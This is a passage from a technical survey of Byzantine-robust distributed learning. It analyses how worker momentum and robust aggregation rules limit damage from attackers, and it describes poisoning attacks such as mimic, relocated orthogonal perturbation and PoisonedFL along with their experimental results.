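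Suppose L, σ, c and F are all 1, and five of 25 workers are Byzantine. For 10,000 rounds, the theorem gives η ≈ 0.0044 and β ≈ 0.965, and the proof bounds the average squared gradient by about 0.2. For a million rounds, β rises to about 0.997 and the bound falls to 0.02. But c = 1 is only an assumption for this example, and the proven value for centred clipping is 4,000. With that value and two of 20 workers Byzantine, the bound after 10,000 rounds is about 80. This guarantees nothing, because when L and F are 1 the squared gradient can't exceed 2 even at the start of training. The theorem establishes how the error falls with T, but the bound is useful only for a rule with a much smaller c.

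Leaving c aside, five attackers among 25 workers multiply the number of rounds needed by six, because they raise the factor 1/n + δ from 0.04 to 0.24. SafeguardSGD's factor, 1/n + δ², only doubles. The difference comes from the assumptions about noise. If every honest message were guaranteed to lie within ρ of the reference, the server could clip at that radius without changing any honest message, and the attackers could cause a squared error of at most δ²ρ². When only the variance is bounded, the server must clip at a larger radius to accommodate rare honest outliers, which lets the attackers cause a larger error.

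Better algorithms cannot remove this factor. In *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) proved a lower bound on the number of rounds that contains it, written as (1 + q)/n for q Byzantine workers. The bound applies even if these workers follow the procedure and only their data are false. For losses whose squared gradient is at least 2μ times the excess loss, they also proved that worker momentum with the trimmed mean comes within a factor L/μ of the bound. Their step size decreases during the run, so the momentum coefficient has to change with it, and earlier proofs do not apply in that case.

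### Tests on CIFAR-10

Karimireddy and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers for 100 epochs, with β set to 0, 0.9 or 0.99. Each worker used batches of only 32 images, which made its gradients noisy and attacks harder to detect. They compared centred clipping with Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median. The attackers used A Little Is Enough, sent −0.1 times the honest average, corrupted their gradients more crudely by bit-flipping, or trained on wrong labels.

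Momentum generally improved every rule, and training was more stable with β = 0.99 than with 0.9. Centred clipping was best in almost every test. With momentum, it performed nearly as well as training without attackers, even under the two attacks of 2019. Karimireddy and colleagues present these results as curves, without a table of accuracies, and repeated each run only twice.

The number of attackers is uncertain. The main text gives 11 for the reversed gradient and five for the other attacks, but the appendix gives 11 for all of them. Two other details suggest 11. The reported shift for A Little Is Enough is z ≈ 1.06, which matches the formula's result for 11 attackers, whereas five would give about 0.25. The comparison without attackers used 14 workers, which is 25 minus 11. With either number, the fraction of attackers, δ, was well above 0.1, the limit up to which the guarantee of centred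 clipping holds.

### A general analysis for other rules

Farhadkhani and colleagues set out in 2022 to cover rules that engineers already used, without requiring the server to know σ. They call a rule a resilient averaging rule if, for every set of n messages and every choice S of n − q of them,

‖output − average of S‖ ≤ λ · (largest distance between two messages in S).

The coefficient λ depends on the rule. If all honest messages are identical, the right-hand side is zero and the output must equal that message. Worker momentum brings honest messages closer together as β approaches 1, so it forces the output of any such rule towards their average.

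| Rule | λ | 25 workers, five Byzantine |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-diameter averaging | 2q/(n − q) | 0.50 |
| Geometric median | 1 + (n − q)/√(n(n − 2q)) | 2.03 |
| Krum (a variant) | 1 + √((n − q)/(n − 2q)) | 2.15 |
| Trimmed mean | Δq/(n − q) | 2.24 |
| Coordinate-wise median | Δn/(2(n − q)) | 5.59 |
| Lowest possible | q/(n − q) | 0.25 |

Here Δ is the smaller of 2√(n − q) and √d. Minimum-diameter averaging averages the tightest cluster of n − q messages. Finding that cluster requires an exhaustive search, but with five Byzantine workers out of 25 there are only 53,130 groups to check.

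For every rule in the table and any q below n/2, Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that the expected squared gradient is at most of order

√((σ²/T)(1/(n − q) + λ²(n − q))).

Raising β reduces the drift, the distance between each honest message and the honest average, but increases the deviation of that average from the true gradient. The best compromise in the proof is β = √(1 − 24Lη), or α ≈ 12Lη for small steps, which is close to the 8Lη of Karimireddy and colleagues.

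With minimum-diameter averaging, the bound gets worse as the number of workers grows, even if the Byzantine fraction stays the same. Doubling the number of workers leaves λ unchanged but doubles λ²(n − q). This happens because λ is defined using the distance between the two honest messages furthest apart. The later coefficient κ avoids the problem by using the average squared distance instead.

Farhadkhani and colleagues ran much larger experiments than those of 2021, with 7,560 training runs on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They tested six values of β from 0 to 0.999 against the same two attacks from 2019, as well as reversed gradients and wrong labels. In the tests they highlight, five of 15 workers were Byzantine on MNIST and five of 25 on CIFAR-10. Resilient rules with β = 0.99 reached about the same accuracy in these tests as training without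 attackers. With β = 0, the attackers could do serious damage, most clearly with A Little Is Enough.

Momentum was not enough by itself. Comparative gradient elimination, which filters messages by their length, did equally badly on CIFAR-10 without momentum (β = 0) and with it (β = 0.99). The rule does not meet the definition, because a false message of ordinary length can pass the filter even if all honest workers send the same message.

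Centred clipping gave mixed results. At β = 0.99, it withstood the A Little Is Enough attack but lost a lot of accuracy when the attackers used wrong labels, a problem Karimireddy and colleagues had not reported. At β = 0.9, it could do well. The clipping radius may explain some of this, because the right radius depends on the noise in the messages, which depends on β.

### Reducing the lag

With ordinary momentum, a worker adds each new gradient to an average of gradients from earlier positions. Momentum-based variance reduction, which Karimireddy and colleagues also adapted to Byzantine workers, corrects that average for the model's latest move. In each round, a worker draws a new sample and computes two gradients on it, one at the current parameters and one at the previous parameters. It then sends

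dᵢ ← gᵢ(xₜ) + (1 − α)(dᵢ − gᵢ(xₜ₋₁)).

The difference gᵢ(xₜ) − gᵢ(xₜ₋₁) measures how much the gradient has changed since the last round. Both gradients use the same sample, so most of the noise cancels. If the noise doesn't depend on the parameters, it cancels completely and the correction removes the lag exactly.

Since the lag no longer limits α so strictly, the server can take larger steps and average over more rounds. In the theorem, η is of order T^(−1/3), α is of order T^(−2/3), and the expected squared gradient falls as T^(−2/3) instead of T^(−1/2). Reducing it tenfold takes about 32 times as many rounds, compared with 100 times as many for ordinary momentum. Each worker must compute two gradients per round. The proof also requires gradients on individual samples to change smoothly on average, which is a stronger assumption than smoothness of the overall gradient. Without attackers,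 this is the fastest rate possible under these assumptions. Karimireddy and colleagues tested only ordinary momentum, so their experiments do not show whether the faster rate matters in practice.

In 2026, Malinovsky and colleagues analysed another correction, in which workers compute their gradients at a point further along the model's path. If the curvature of the loss also changes smoothly, the number of rounds needed to reach a gradient of length ε falls from order ε⁻⁴ to order ε^(−3.5) when no worker is Byzantine.

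### Later tests and variants

Later tests were less favourable than those of Karimireddy and of Farhadkhani and their colleagues. Yang, Shi and Li (2024), in *On the Effect of Batch Size in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with eight workers and found that existing methods lost significant accuracy under attack, even with worker momentum. Larger batches helped considerably. They also had the server divide the aggregate by its length before each update, so that attackers could change the direction of a step but not its size. According to their bound, the best batch size for this version still increases with the Byzantine fraction but, unlike that for ordinary worker momentum, does not depend on the gradient budget.

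*Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Learning via Compressed Momentum Filtering*, a 2024 paper, combines worker momentum with compressed messages, which are useful when workers have slow connections. With compression, it is still possible to reach the best accuracy that standard robust methods can guarantee.

Malinovsky and colleagues used the 2021 method as a baseline, with the geometric median in place of centred clipping and β = 0.9. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 500 rounds with 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, and gave the honest workers very different data. When the attackers copied an honest worker's messages, the baseline reached only 29.7% accuracy. Accuracy was 84.3% with the same messages and aggregation rule but the Muon optimiser, which orthogonalises the aggregated momentum of each weight matrix before the update. Much of that gap probably reflects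 how quickly each method learns in 500 rounds, since two other ways of scaling the update reached only 49% and 54% without any attack.

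## 2021 to 2026: what momentum can and cannot remove when workers hold different data

The guarantees for worker momentum assume that all honest workers sample from the same pool of data. In a data centre, the server can arrange this by shuffling the data before training. It cannot do so in federated learning, where the data have to stay on phones or in hospitals. A worker that holds only pictures of cats sends gradients that differ from everyone else's in the same way every round. Averaging over time does not remove this difference, so a Byzantine worker can send gradients with a persistent error and pass for an honest worker with unusual data.

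### The part of the spread that does not shrink

Write fᵢ for the loss on worker i's data and f for the average of fᵢ over the h honest workers, which is now the loss to be minimised. The usual measure of heterogeneity is a number ζ² such that, for every x,

(1/h) Σᵢ ‖∇fᵢ(x) − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ ζ².

If the model moves slowly, the message of a worker that uses momentum is ∇fᵢ(x) plus some leftover noise. The average squared distance of honest messages from their mean is then at most about

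σ²α/(2 − α) + ζ².

Reducing α shrinks the first term but does not change the second. The table shows the effect when ζ = σ/4 and a fifth of the workers are Byzantine. As before, the hidden bias is roughly √δ times the spread.

| β | Spread from noise | Spread from data | Hidden bias, equal data | Hidden bias, unequal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | σ² | 0.0625σ² | 0.45σ | 0.46σ |
| 0.9 | 0.053σ² | 0.0625σ² | 0.10σ | 0.15σ |
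| 0.99 | 0.005σ² | 0.0625σ² | 0.03σ | 0.12σ |
| 0.999 | 0.0005σ² | 0.0625σ² | 0.01σ | 0.11σ |

With equal data, each extra nine in β (from 0.9 to 0.99, for example) cuts the bias to about a third of its previous value or less, but with unequal data the bias never falls below 0.11σ, and most of the reduction comes from raising β to 0.9. Once α is below about 2ζ²/σ², here 0.125, differences in the data account for most of the remaining spread, so more momentum mainly makes the messages older.

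### Why better records do not help

A server that kept a complete history of every worker would face the same limit. Suppose 160 of 200 workers have the loss μx²/2, the other 40 have the loss μ(x − c)²/2, and there is no sampling noise. The right answer is x = 0.2c, the minimum of the average loss, if everyone is honest, but x = 0 if the 40 are Byzantine and have made up their data.

In the proof about memoryless methods, the two worlds matched only after someone shuffled the workers in each round. Here the same 40 workers send the same messages in both worlds, so their records match as well. The best compromise is x = 0.1c, where the excess loss in either world is

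δζ²/(8(1 − δ)μ) = ζ²/(32μ).

This bound has the same form as the lower bound for memoryless methods, δσ²/μ, with ζ in place of σ. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2022) proved more generally that even with the best rule that ignores workers' identities, the gradient norm can stay of order √δ·ζ.

It is unclear whose data should count. A server that favours answers near x = 0 limits the influence of dishonest workers, but also that of any honest minority with unusual data.

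### Mimic: a lie made of honest messages

The 2022 paper also introduced the mimic attack, in which every Byzantine worker copies the messages of one honest worker. A filter that judges messages by their content cannot reject the copies without also rejecting the original.

With 25 workers, five of them copying worker 7, the plain average becomes

honest average + 0.2 × (worker 7's message − honest average).

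If all workers draw on the same data, the difference in brackets is sampling noise with no lasting direction, so its effects mostly cancel. With unequal data, the difference also contains ∇f₇ − ∇f, which can point the same way for a long time, so the same copying can produce a time-coupled perturbation instead of a time-independent one.

Krum is especially vulnerable. It scores each message by the sum of its squared distances to its 18 nearest neighbours and selects the message with the lowest score. For worker 7 and its copies, five of those distances are zero and 13 are to other workers. Krum therefore selects one of these messages unless worker 7's squared distances to the others are at least 18/13 (about 1.4) times the typical value. If this happens every round, the server trains on worker 7's data alone.

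### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

Bucketing, the defence proposed in the same paper, makes the messages more alike before the server applies the robust rule. In each round, the server shuffles the messages, divides them into groups of s, averages each group and applies the rule to the averages. Averaging s messages from different honest workers divides their squared spread by about s, whether the spread comes from noise or from differences in the workers' data. Momentum cannot reduce the spread that comes from data, because it only averages each worker's own gradients over time.

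However, one false message contaminates a whole bucket, so buckets of size s can raise the Byzantine share by a factor of s. Whether bucketing is worthwhile depends on the number of attackers. Krum's coefficient κ, which bounds its squared error relative to the honest workers' squared spread, is 6(n − q)/(n − 2q), and this stays above 6 however rare attackers are. With 200 workers, four of them Byzantine, κ is about 6.1. Buckets of ten leave 20 averages, at most four of them contaminated. This raises κ to 8 but divides the squared spread by ten, so the squared error is at most about 0.8 times the original squared spread.

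With buckets of two, five Byzantine workers out of 25 may contaminate five of the 13 buckets. Bucketing doubles Krum's coefficient from 8 to 16 but halves the spread, so the guarantee does not improve.

Nearest-neighbour mixing, from *Fixing by Mixing*, does not rely on a shuffle. The server replaces each message with the average of the n − q messages nearest to it, counting the message itself. Suppose four honest workers send 0, 1, 2 and 3, whose average is 1.5, and a Byzantine worker sends 5. Each message has four nearest messages:

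- For 0, 1 and 2, these are the four honest ones, so each becomes 1.5.
- For 3, they are 1, 2, 3 and 5, so it becomes 2.75.
- For 5, they are also 1, 2, 3 and 5, so it becomes 2.75.

Mixing changes the median from 2 to exactly 1.5. A false message enters an honest worker's average only if it is at least as close as the honest message it displaces. Mixing therefore excludes distant false messages and dilutes nearby ones.

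Malinovsky and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, five of them Byzantine. They split each class among the workers using shares drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with concentration 0.1, which gives most of a class to a few workers. All runs in this table used worker momentum with β = 0.9 and the Muon optimiser.

| Before the robust rule | Median, reversed gradient | Median, mimic | Geometric median, reversed gradient | Geometric median, mimic |
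|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.4% | 29.9% | 76.2% | 78.1% |
| Buckets of two | 28.0% | 64.9% | 78.4% | 84.3% |
| Buckets of four | 55.9% | 75.0% | 79.5% | 85.3% |
| Mixing | 66.9% | 84.8% | 67.1% | 84.7% |

Mixing kept the coordinate-wise median from failing and made the two rules almost equivalent, but it lowered the geometric median's score by nine points against the reversed gradient. Buckets of four helped both rules even though five attackers can contaminate five of the seven buckets, which is more than any guarantee covers.

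This is probably because larger buckets bring the result closer to a plain average, which resists these attacks well. With buckets of two and no robust rule, accuracy was 88.3% against the reversed gradient and 88.2% against mimic. Five copies of the reversed honest average reduce the plain average to 0.6 times the honest one, but Muon's update does not depend on the length.

### The error floor

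Ruan and colleagues worked out how much error remains for any rule with robustness coefficient κ. Their measure of heterogeneity lets the differences between workers grow with the gradient:

(1/h) Σᵢ ‖∇fᵢ(x) − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ ζ² + B²‖∇f(x)‖².

After enough rounds, with small enough steps, their bounds on the average squared gradient approach the following floors, up to constant factors:

| | Floor |
|---|---|
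| Robust aggregation without momentum | κ(σ² + ζ²)/(1 − κB²) |
| Robust aggregation with worker momentum | κζ²/(1 − κB²) |

Momentum removes the σ² term, but the rest of the error still falls at a rate of 1/√T. For losses whose squared gradient norm is at least 2μ times the excess loss, the floors on the excess loss are the same expressions divided by μ.

The constant B matters because some heterogeneity leaves no floor on the error. If a model is large enough to fit every worker's data, all the honest losses can share a minimum. The workers' gradients then differ during training but are all zero at that minimum, so ζ can be zero. κB² must be small so that the aggregation rule's error stays smaller than the gradient, since otherwise the attackers could reverse the update.

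A one-parameter example gives the same floor. Take the loss μx²/2 and a rule that errs by the maximum its coefficient allows, always in the same direction. The model comes to rest where the gradient balances the error:

μ²x² = κ(ζ² + B²μ²x²).

Solving for the squared gradient μ²x² gives κζ²/(1 − κB²). Ruan and colleagues prove the lower bound with a rule of this kind, as in their result for equal data, so the upper bound is tight if only κ is known about the rule.

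Shi and colleagues had proved the lower bound for B = 0 in 2025, for a wider class of methods. In this class, workers may send any non-negative combination of their past gradients, which covers momentum and large batches, and the server may use all its earlier aggregates. The remaining gradient is still of order √κ·ζ. Sampling noise does not appear in this bound and affects only the number of gradients needed to get close to it.

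In their 2022 bound, Karimireddy and colleagues let the server choose the best rule, whereas Shi and colleagues assume the worst rule with a given coefficient. For Krum with five attackers among 25 workers, the first bound gives a squared gradient of order 0.2ζ² and the second up to 8ζ².

A third result connects the two. Ruan and colleagues cite a 2023 bound by Allouah and colleagues for deterministic algorithms, which puts the smallest possible error at order

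δζ²/(1 − (2 + B²)δ).

The lowest coefficient any rule can have is δ/(1 − 2δ), and substituting it into κζ²/(1 − κB²) gives this expression. So a server with a near-optimal rule and worker momentum can gain little beyond constant factors. The expression becomes infinite at δ = 1/(2 + B²), so with B = 1, robust training can break down when a third of the workers are Byzantine, well short of half.

Ruan and colleagues trained models on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 17 workers that held different data. Four of the workers were Byzantine, and each batch had one image for MNIST and four for CIFAR-10. Momentum helped against wrong labels, reversed gradients and the A Little Is Enough attack, but every run fell short of plain averaging over only the honest workers. A gap remained even without attackers, so part of it comes from using a robust rule when workers hold different data.

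Malinovsky and colleagues varied how much the workers' data differed. When eight of 25 workers sent −0.1 times the honest average, accuracy was 69.1% at a Dirichlet concentration of 0.1, 86.9% at 1 and 90.1% at 10, where the workers' data are nearly alike.

### Exact gradients from finite datasets

If each worker has a fixed dataset, it can also remove sampling noise with stored gradients, as in the 2020 method of Wu and colleagues. A worker with m items keeps an old gradient sⱼ for each item j. In each round it picks an item at random, computes that item's current gradient ∇ℓⱼ(x) and sends

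∇ℓⱼ(x) − sⱼ + (s₁ + … + s_m)/m.

Averaged over the choice of j, the message equals the worker's full gradient ∇fᵢ(x), so it does not lag behind the model as momentum does. Its noise comes only from the difference ∇ℓⱼ(x) − sⱼ, which vanishes as the model converges. But the message then converges to ∇fᵢ(x), which still differs from ∇f(x), so even computing the full gradient on each worker every round would not reduce ζ².

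Storage is the main obstacle. In the CIFAR-10 tests with five attackers, an honest worker has 2,250 images on average and the network has 11 million parameters, so storing a gradient for each image would take around 100 gigabytes per worker. Byz-VR-MARINA, a 2023 method by Gorbunov and colleagues, avoids storing these gradients. In most rounds, the worker updates its previous estimate with the change in gradient on a small sample, but with probability p it computes a full gradient instead.

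Li, Liu and Yi (2026), in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication*, avoid full gradients altogether. Each worker in their method, Byz-DM21, averages its gradients twice and sends only part of the result:

1. It updates an ordinary running average, v ← (1 − α)v + αg.
2. It averages the averages, u ← (1 − α)u + αv.
3. It compares u with w, the server's current copy of its message, and sends only the largest entries of u − w. In the experiments, this was a tenth of them.
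4. The worker and the server both add these entries to w, and the server applies a robust rule to the copies.

Entries that the worker leaves out remain in the difference u − w, so they get another chance in later rounds.

Li and colleagues prove that the second averaging roughly halves the noise variance when α is small. A single average with half the α has almost the same noise and the same average age, but the double average changes more smoothly. At β = 0.9, noise moves a single average by about 0.10σ from one round to the next, a single average with half the α by 0.05σ, and a double average by only about 0.017σ. A message that changes slowly is easier to keep up to date by sending only a tenth of its entries.

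A second version, Byz-VR-DM21, replaces the first average with momentum-based variance reduction, which corrects old gradients for the model's latest update. This reduces the number of rounds needed to reach a gradient of length ε from order ε⁻⁴ to order ε⁻³.

Neither version lowers the floor, which is of order κζ². The guarantee also covers only target gradient norms of at least 8√κ·ζ. With five attackers among 25 workers and the lowest possible κ, this minimum is 4.6ζ, so the proven speed applies only while the gradient is much larger than the differences between workers. The bound for Byz-VR-MARINA has a floor of order κζ²/p when B = 0, which is ten times as high if workers compute full gradients in a tenth of the rounds.

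The main tests used logistic regression on a small benchmark, with eight of the 20 workers Byzantine, under four kinds of attack. Both new methods reduced the training loss faster than the alternatives, and Byz-VR-MARINA fluctuated considerably under attack. Logistic regression is a convex problem and much easier than training a neural network, although Li and colleagues also tested image classification.

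### Steps of fixed length

The server can also limit the harm from the remaining bias by dividing the combined momentum by its length before each update. Yang and colleagues analysed this method for equal data. Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness*, extended the analysis to unequal data and to losses whose gradient can change faster where it is larger. Fixed-length steps help with such losses because an ordinary step from a steep region can overshoot badly.

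After T rounds, the smallest expected gradient length is at most of order T^(−1/4), plus a floor of 4κ₁ζ, where κ₁ bounds the rule's error relative to the average unsquared distance of honest messages from their mean. Using unsquared distances makes the floor look worse than it needs to. An argument by Malinovsky and colleagues implies that κ₁ is at least (1 − δ)/(2(1 − 2δ)) for any rule, which is more than one half even when there are few attackers. The floor in this bound therefore never falls below 2ζ, whereas the floor based on squared distances shrinks with δ if the rule is good enough.

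Bolatov and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with 20 workers, three of them Byzantine. They sorted the images by digit before dividing them among the workers, used β = 0.9 and applied nearest-neighbour mixing before each robust rule. Fixed-length steps reached about 86% accuracy against reversed gradients, compared with 82% for ordinary momentum with a decreasing step size and 77% to 79% with a constant one. The methods performed about equally well when attackers used wrong labels, or behaved honestly for 50 rounds before sending −2 times the average.

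### Byzantine-robust Muon

Muon applies the same idea to each weight matrix. Any matrix M can be written as USVᵀ, where U and V have orthonormal columns and the diagonal matrix S holds the singular values, which measure how strongly M acts in each direction. Muon replaces M with UVᵀ, so that every direction counts equally. An exact decomposition would be slow, so the server approximates UVᵀ with five iterations of the Newton–Schulz method.

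In *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, workers send their momentum, the server combines it with a robust rule, and Muon turns the result into an update. Its theory again has a noise term that shrinks with √α and a heterogeneity term that does not. The guarantee is weak in practice. For an exact geometric median with a fifth of the workers Byzantine, the proof requires B < 3/32, and the floor is at least 10.7ζ.

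The main experiment used the same workers and data as the comparison of bucketing and mixing, with 500 rounds, batches of 128 images, β = 0.9 and the geometric median over buckets of two. The five attackers used mimic, multiples of the honest average, and an attack that Malinovsky and colleagues call adaptive. The adaptive attack shifts the honest average in every parameter by about 0.45 standard deviations, in the direction opposite to the average's sign in that parameter. This combines the size of the shift in A Little Is Enough with the direction of inner product manipulation.

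| Update | No attack | Average × −1 | Average × −0.1 | Mimic | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | 39.8% | 29.2% | 32.9% | 29.7% | 25.1% |
| Fixed length | 49.0% | 34.8% | 42.3% | 44.3% | 30.4% |
| Signs only | 54.3% | 41.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Muon | 88.0% | 78.4% | 83.9% | 84.3% | 74.0% |

Muon was far ahead in every column, but mostly because it learns faster. It lost 14 points under the adaptive attack, about as much as the ordinary step (15) or the sign update (13). To separate speed from robustness, Malinovsky and colleagues continued training a Muon-trained model for 200 rounds with either Muon or a simpler scaling of each matrix. Without an attack, the two finished within 0.6 points of each other. When the attackers sent −5 times the honest average, Muon lost 1.9 points less than the simpler scaling. Under an adaptive attack 30 times as strong as the one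 in the table, it lost 0.8 points less, a difference small enough to be chance.

The damage is also uneven across classes, which the average does not show. Under the original adaptive attack, accuracy on the worst of the ten classes was 25.1%, compared with 72.4% without an attack, and it varied widely between runs.

The effect of momentum was less straightforward than the theory suggests. These are the results for Muon with different weights α on the latest gradient:

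| | α = 0.03 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 | α = 1 (no momentum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.3% | 88.0% | 88.2% | 75.5% |
| Average × −0.1 | 63.9% | 83.3% | 85.6% | 74.9% |
| Adaptive | 51.0% | 74.0% | 82.7% | 73.4% |
| Points lost to the adaptive attack | 27.3 | 14.0 | 5.5 | 2.1 |

A moderate amount of momentum gave the best accuracy, and α = 0.03 was worse than no momentum when there was an attack. This is partly because of lag, as gradients at α = 0.03 are 32 rounds old on average and the run lasted only 500 rounds. On MNIST, with 1,500 rounds, Bolatov and colleagues found that β from 0.9 to 0.99 worked best.

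Lag does not obviously explain the last row, where the attack does more damage as momentum increases. Momentum may also make the attack's direction more consistent, though nobody has tested this. The attackers take their direction from the honest average. Without momentum, sampling noise keeps changing the signs of that average's smaller entries, so part of the attack's effect cancels from round to round. Momentum would make those signs persist, allowing the effect to accumulate.

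Robust aggregation outperformed plain averaging only under a stronger attack. In a further test, the attackers tried just four candidate messages on the geometric median each round and sent the most harmful one. Accuracy fell from 88.7% to 10.0%, no better than guessing, with plain averaging over buckets, and from 88.1% to 36.5% with the geometric median.

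## 2022 to 2026: attacks designed against defences with memory

An attacker who knows what a server has stored from earlier rounds can tailor messages to it. Centred clipping stores only the previous aggregate, which it uses as the reference point for new messages. The server sends every worker the current model, so an attacker can recover the aggregate by subtracting two successive models and dividing by the step size. Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022) designed an attack that uses the recovered aggregate in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*. Against centred clipping with β = 0.99, the attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 49%, compared with about 85% under the two attacks of 2019.

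### Aiming at the reference point

Earlier attackers added their perturbation to the current honest average, which makes centred clipping more effective against them. Suppose the honest average lies 3 units from the reference, the attackers shift it by 1 unit at right angles to that gap, and the clipping radius τ is 1. The false message is √10, or about 3.2 units, from the reference, and the server shortens this distance to 1. The clipped message has a component of 0.95 units towards the honest average and only 0.32 in the attackers' direction. If the attackers add the same shift to the reference instead, the message is exactly τ away and the server does not change it.

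In the attack of Özfatura and colleagues, called relocated orthogonal perturbation, the Byzantine workers do the following in each round:

1. They form a target that is nine tenths the previous aggregate and one tenth the current honest average.
2. They take a vector with a 1 for every parameter and subtract its component along the target, which leaves a vector at right angles to the target.
3. They scale this vector to length 1, add it to the previous aggregate and all send the result.

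The attackers start from the same vector of ones every time, and momentum makes the target change slowly, so the perturbation keeps much the same direction from round to round.

The angle matters because the server checks only the length. If a fifth of the workers push directly against the update, they mostly make it shorter. If they push at right angles to it, they move the model somewhere the honest workers were not heading. Özfatura and colleagues tried several angles against centred clipping on CIFAR-10, with five of 25 workers Byzantine:

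| Angle between perturbation and target | Accuracy, β = 0.9 | Accuracy, β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 68.1% | 55.0% |
| 60° | 60.9% | 50.9% |
| 90° | 46.2% | 49.3% |
| 120° | 40.4% | 57.2% |
| 135° | 44.8% | 61.5% |
| 180° (reversed) | 68.3% | 78.5% |

Checking the angle as well might not help the server. At τ = 0.1 and β = 0.9, the false messages had a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the previous aggregate (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). The honest average had a similarity of only 0.2, so it looked like the outlier.

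Once a perturbation gets through, it becomes part of the next reference point. Honest messages pull the reference back, but the server may shorten those too. Let e be the error of the reference in the attackers' direction and s the typical distance of an honest message from the honest average. If the noise is roughly at right angles to the attack, honest messages lie about √(s² + e²) from the reference. When this is more than τ, the server shortens them to τ, and in each round

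- the honest workers pull the reference back by (1 − δ)τ·e/√(s² + e²), and
- the attackers push it forward by δτ.

These balance when e/√(s² + e²) = δ/(1 − δ). For δ = 0.2, that gives e ≈ 0.26s, whatever the radius. But if τ is larger than the honest distances, the server shortens nothing and the error settles at δτ/(1 − δ), or 0.25τ. Momentum reduces s, so it lowers the error when the radius is small. When the radius is large, more momentum does not help, because the error depends only on τ.

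The accuracies fit this quite well. All the results below are for CIFAR-10 with equal data and five of 25 workers Byzantine.

| Rule | Attack | β = 0 | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred clipping, τ = 0.1 | Relocated | 20.3% | 39.8% | 64.8% |
| Centred clipping, τ = 0.1 | A Little Is Enough | 40.7% | 72.2% | 80.1% |
| Centred clipping, τ = 1 | Relocated | 22.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% |
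| Centred clipping, τ = 1 | A Little Is Enough | 36.9% | 80.1% | 84.6% |
| Trimmed mean | Relocated | 60.7% | 61.9% | 65.9% |
| Trimmed mean | A Little Is Enough | 49.6% | 71.8% | 82.9% |

Raising β from 0.9 to 0.99 added 25 points at τ = 0.1 but less than three at τ = 1. The attack also harmed the trimmed mean, which has no reference point, so the choice of reference explains only part of the damage.

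The attackers need only the models that the server sends them if they use the previous aggregate alone as the target. With this target, accuracy under centred clipping was 40.1% at β = 0.9 and 57.0% at β = 0.99. The harm depends on the task. At τ = 1 and β = 0.99, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was 83.8% under the standard attack, about seven points lower than under A Little Is Enough. On CIFAR-100, it was 19.2% under the standard attack and 59.0% under A Little Is Enough.

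### Moving the reference within a round

Özfatura and colleagues proposed a repair, sequential centred clipping, in which the reference changes several times per round:

1. The server sorts the messages by how closely their direction matches the reference and divides them into three clusters.
2. It forms buckets by drawing one message at random from each cluster.
3. It averages a bucket, clips that average around the reference, and uses the result as the reference for the next bucket.

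Attackers cannot tell which bucket they will be in, so they do not know which reference the server will use for their messages. Identical false messages also tend to fall into one cluster, which spreads them over different buckets.

On CIFAR-10, the repair improved accuracy against every attack tested, with both equal and unequal data. At β = 0.9, accuracy came close to the level reached without attackers. A version with two clipping passes fully withstood the relocated attack but did no better than ordinary centred clipping against the other attacks.

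These results are encouraging, but Özfatura and colleagues do not prove convergence, and they did not redesign the attack for a server that uses buckets. They acknowledge that attackers who stay near the current honest average, as in A Little Is Enough, can end up in several clusters and so share a bucket. Some of the improvement may also be unrelated to secrecy. With 25 workers there are nine buckets, each of which can move the reference by τ, so the aggregate can follow the honest workers up to nine times as fast. At a very large radius, the method would be worse than plain averaging because it would output only the average of the last bucket.

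### A direction chosen before training

Özfatura and colleagues also tested how much A Little Is Enough depends on its steady direction. Its perturbations in successive rounds had a cosine similarity of 0.94 without momentum and 0.999 with momentum at β = 0.99. When the attackers reversed the sign of the perturbation every other round, training with the trimmed mean converged normally.

Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, based an attack on keeping a steady direction across rounds. (This is not the Xie of *Fall of Empires*.) They first tested two older attacks on MNIST under the trimmed mean, measuring what share of the signs in a false message flipped from one round to the next. Under an attack by Fang and colleagues, which pushes each parameter against the honest update, about 10% flipped in each of the first 1,000 rounds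 or so, and the model performed badly. In the last 1,500 rounds more than 40% flipped, and the model recovered. Under the other attack, MPAF, which pulls the model towards a random one, more than 35% flipped in every round.

Flipping greatly reduces the total push on a parameter. As a rough calculation, if the sign of the push flips independently with probability f in each round, T pushes of size 1 typically add up to √(T(1 − f)/f). Over 6,000 rounds, this is about 95 for f = 0.4 and 230 for f = 0.1, compared with 6,000 without flips.

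An attack that changes sign over time does not always cancel itself out. Inner product manipulation, for example, changes sign whenever the honest update does, and it still does harm.

The attack of Xie, Fang and Gong, PoisonedFL, rules out flips altogether:

1. Before training, the attackers pick +1 or −1 at random for each parameter and keep these signs for the whole run.
2. In each round, they estimate the size of the honest change in each parameter. They do this by subtracting a rescaled copy of their own last message from the last change in the model. They combine these sizes with the fixed signs.
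3. They scale the message to c times the length of the model's last change, starting with c = 8.
4. They check whether the model has moved in their direction over the past 50 rounds. If it has not, the server is probably filtering them out, so they multiply c by 0.7, down to a minimum of 0.5.

The attackers check their effect by counting the parameters that moved in the direction they chose. About half would match by chance. In a model with a million parameters, a match of 50.12% is enough to pass the test at the 1% level, so the attackers can detect even a slight effect. They do not need to know the aggregation rule or anything about the honest workers. The direction need not be harmful in itself, because a network that moves far enough in a random direction ends up with predictions no better than chance.

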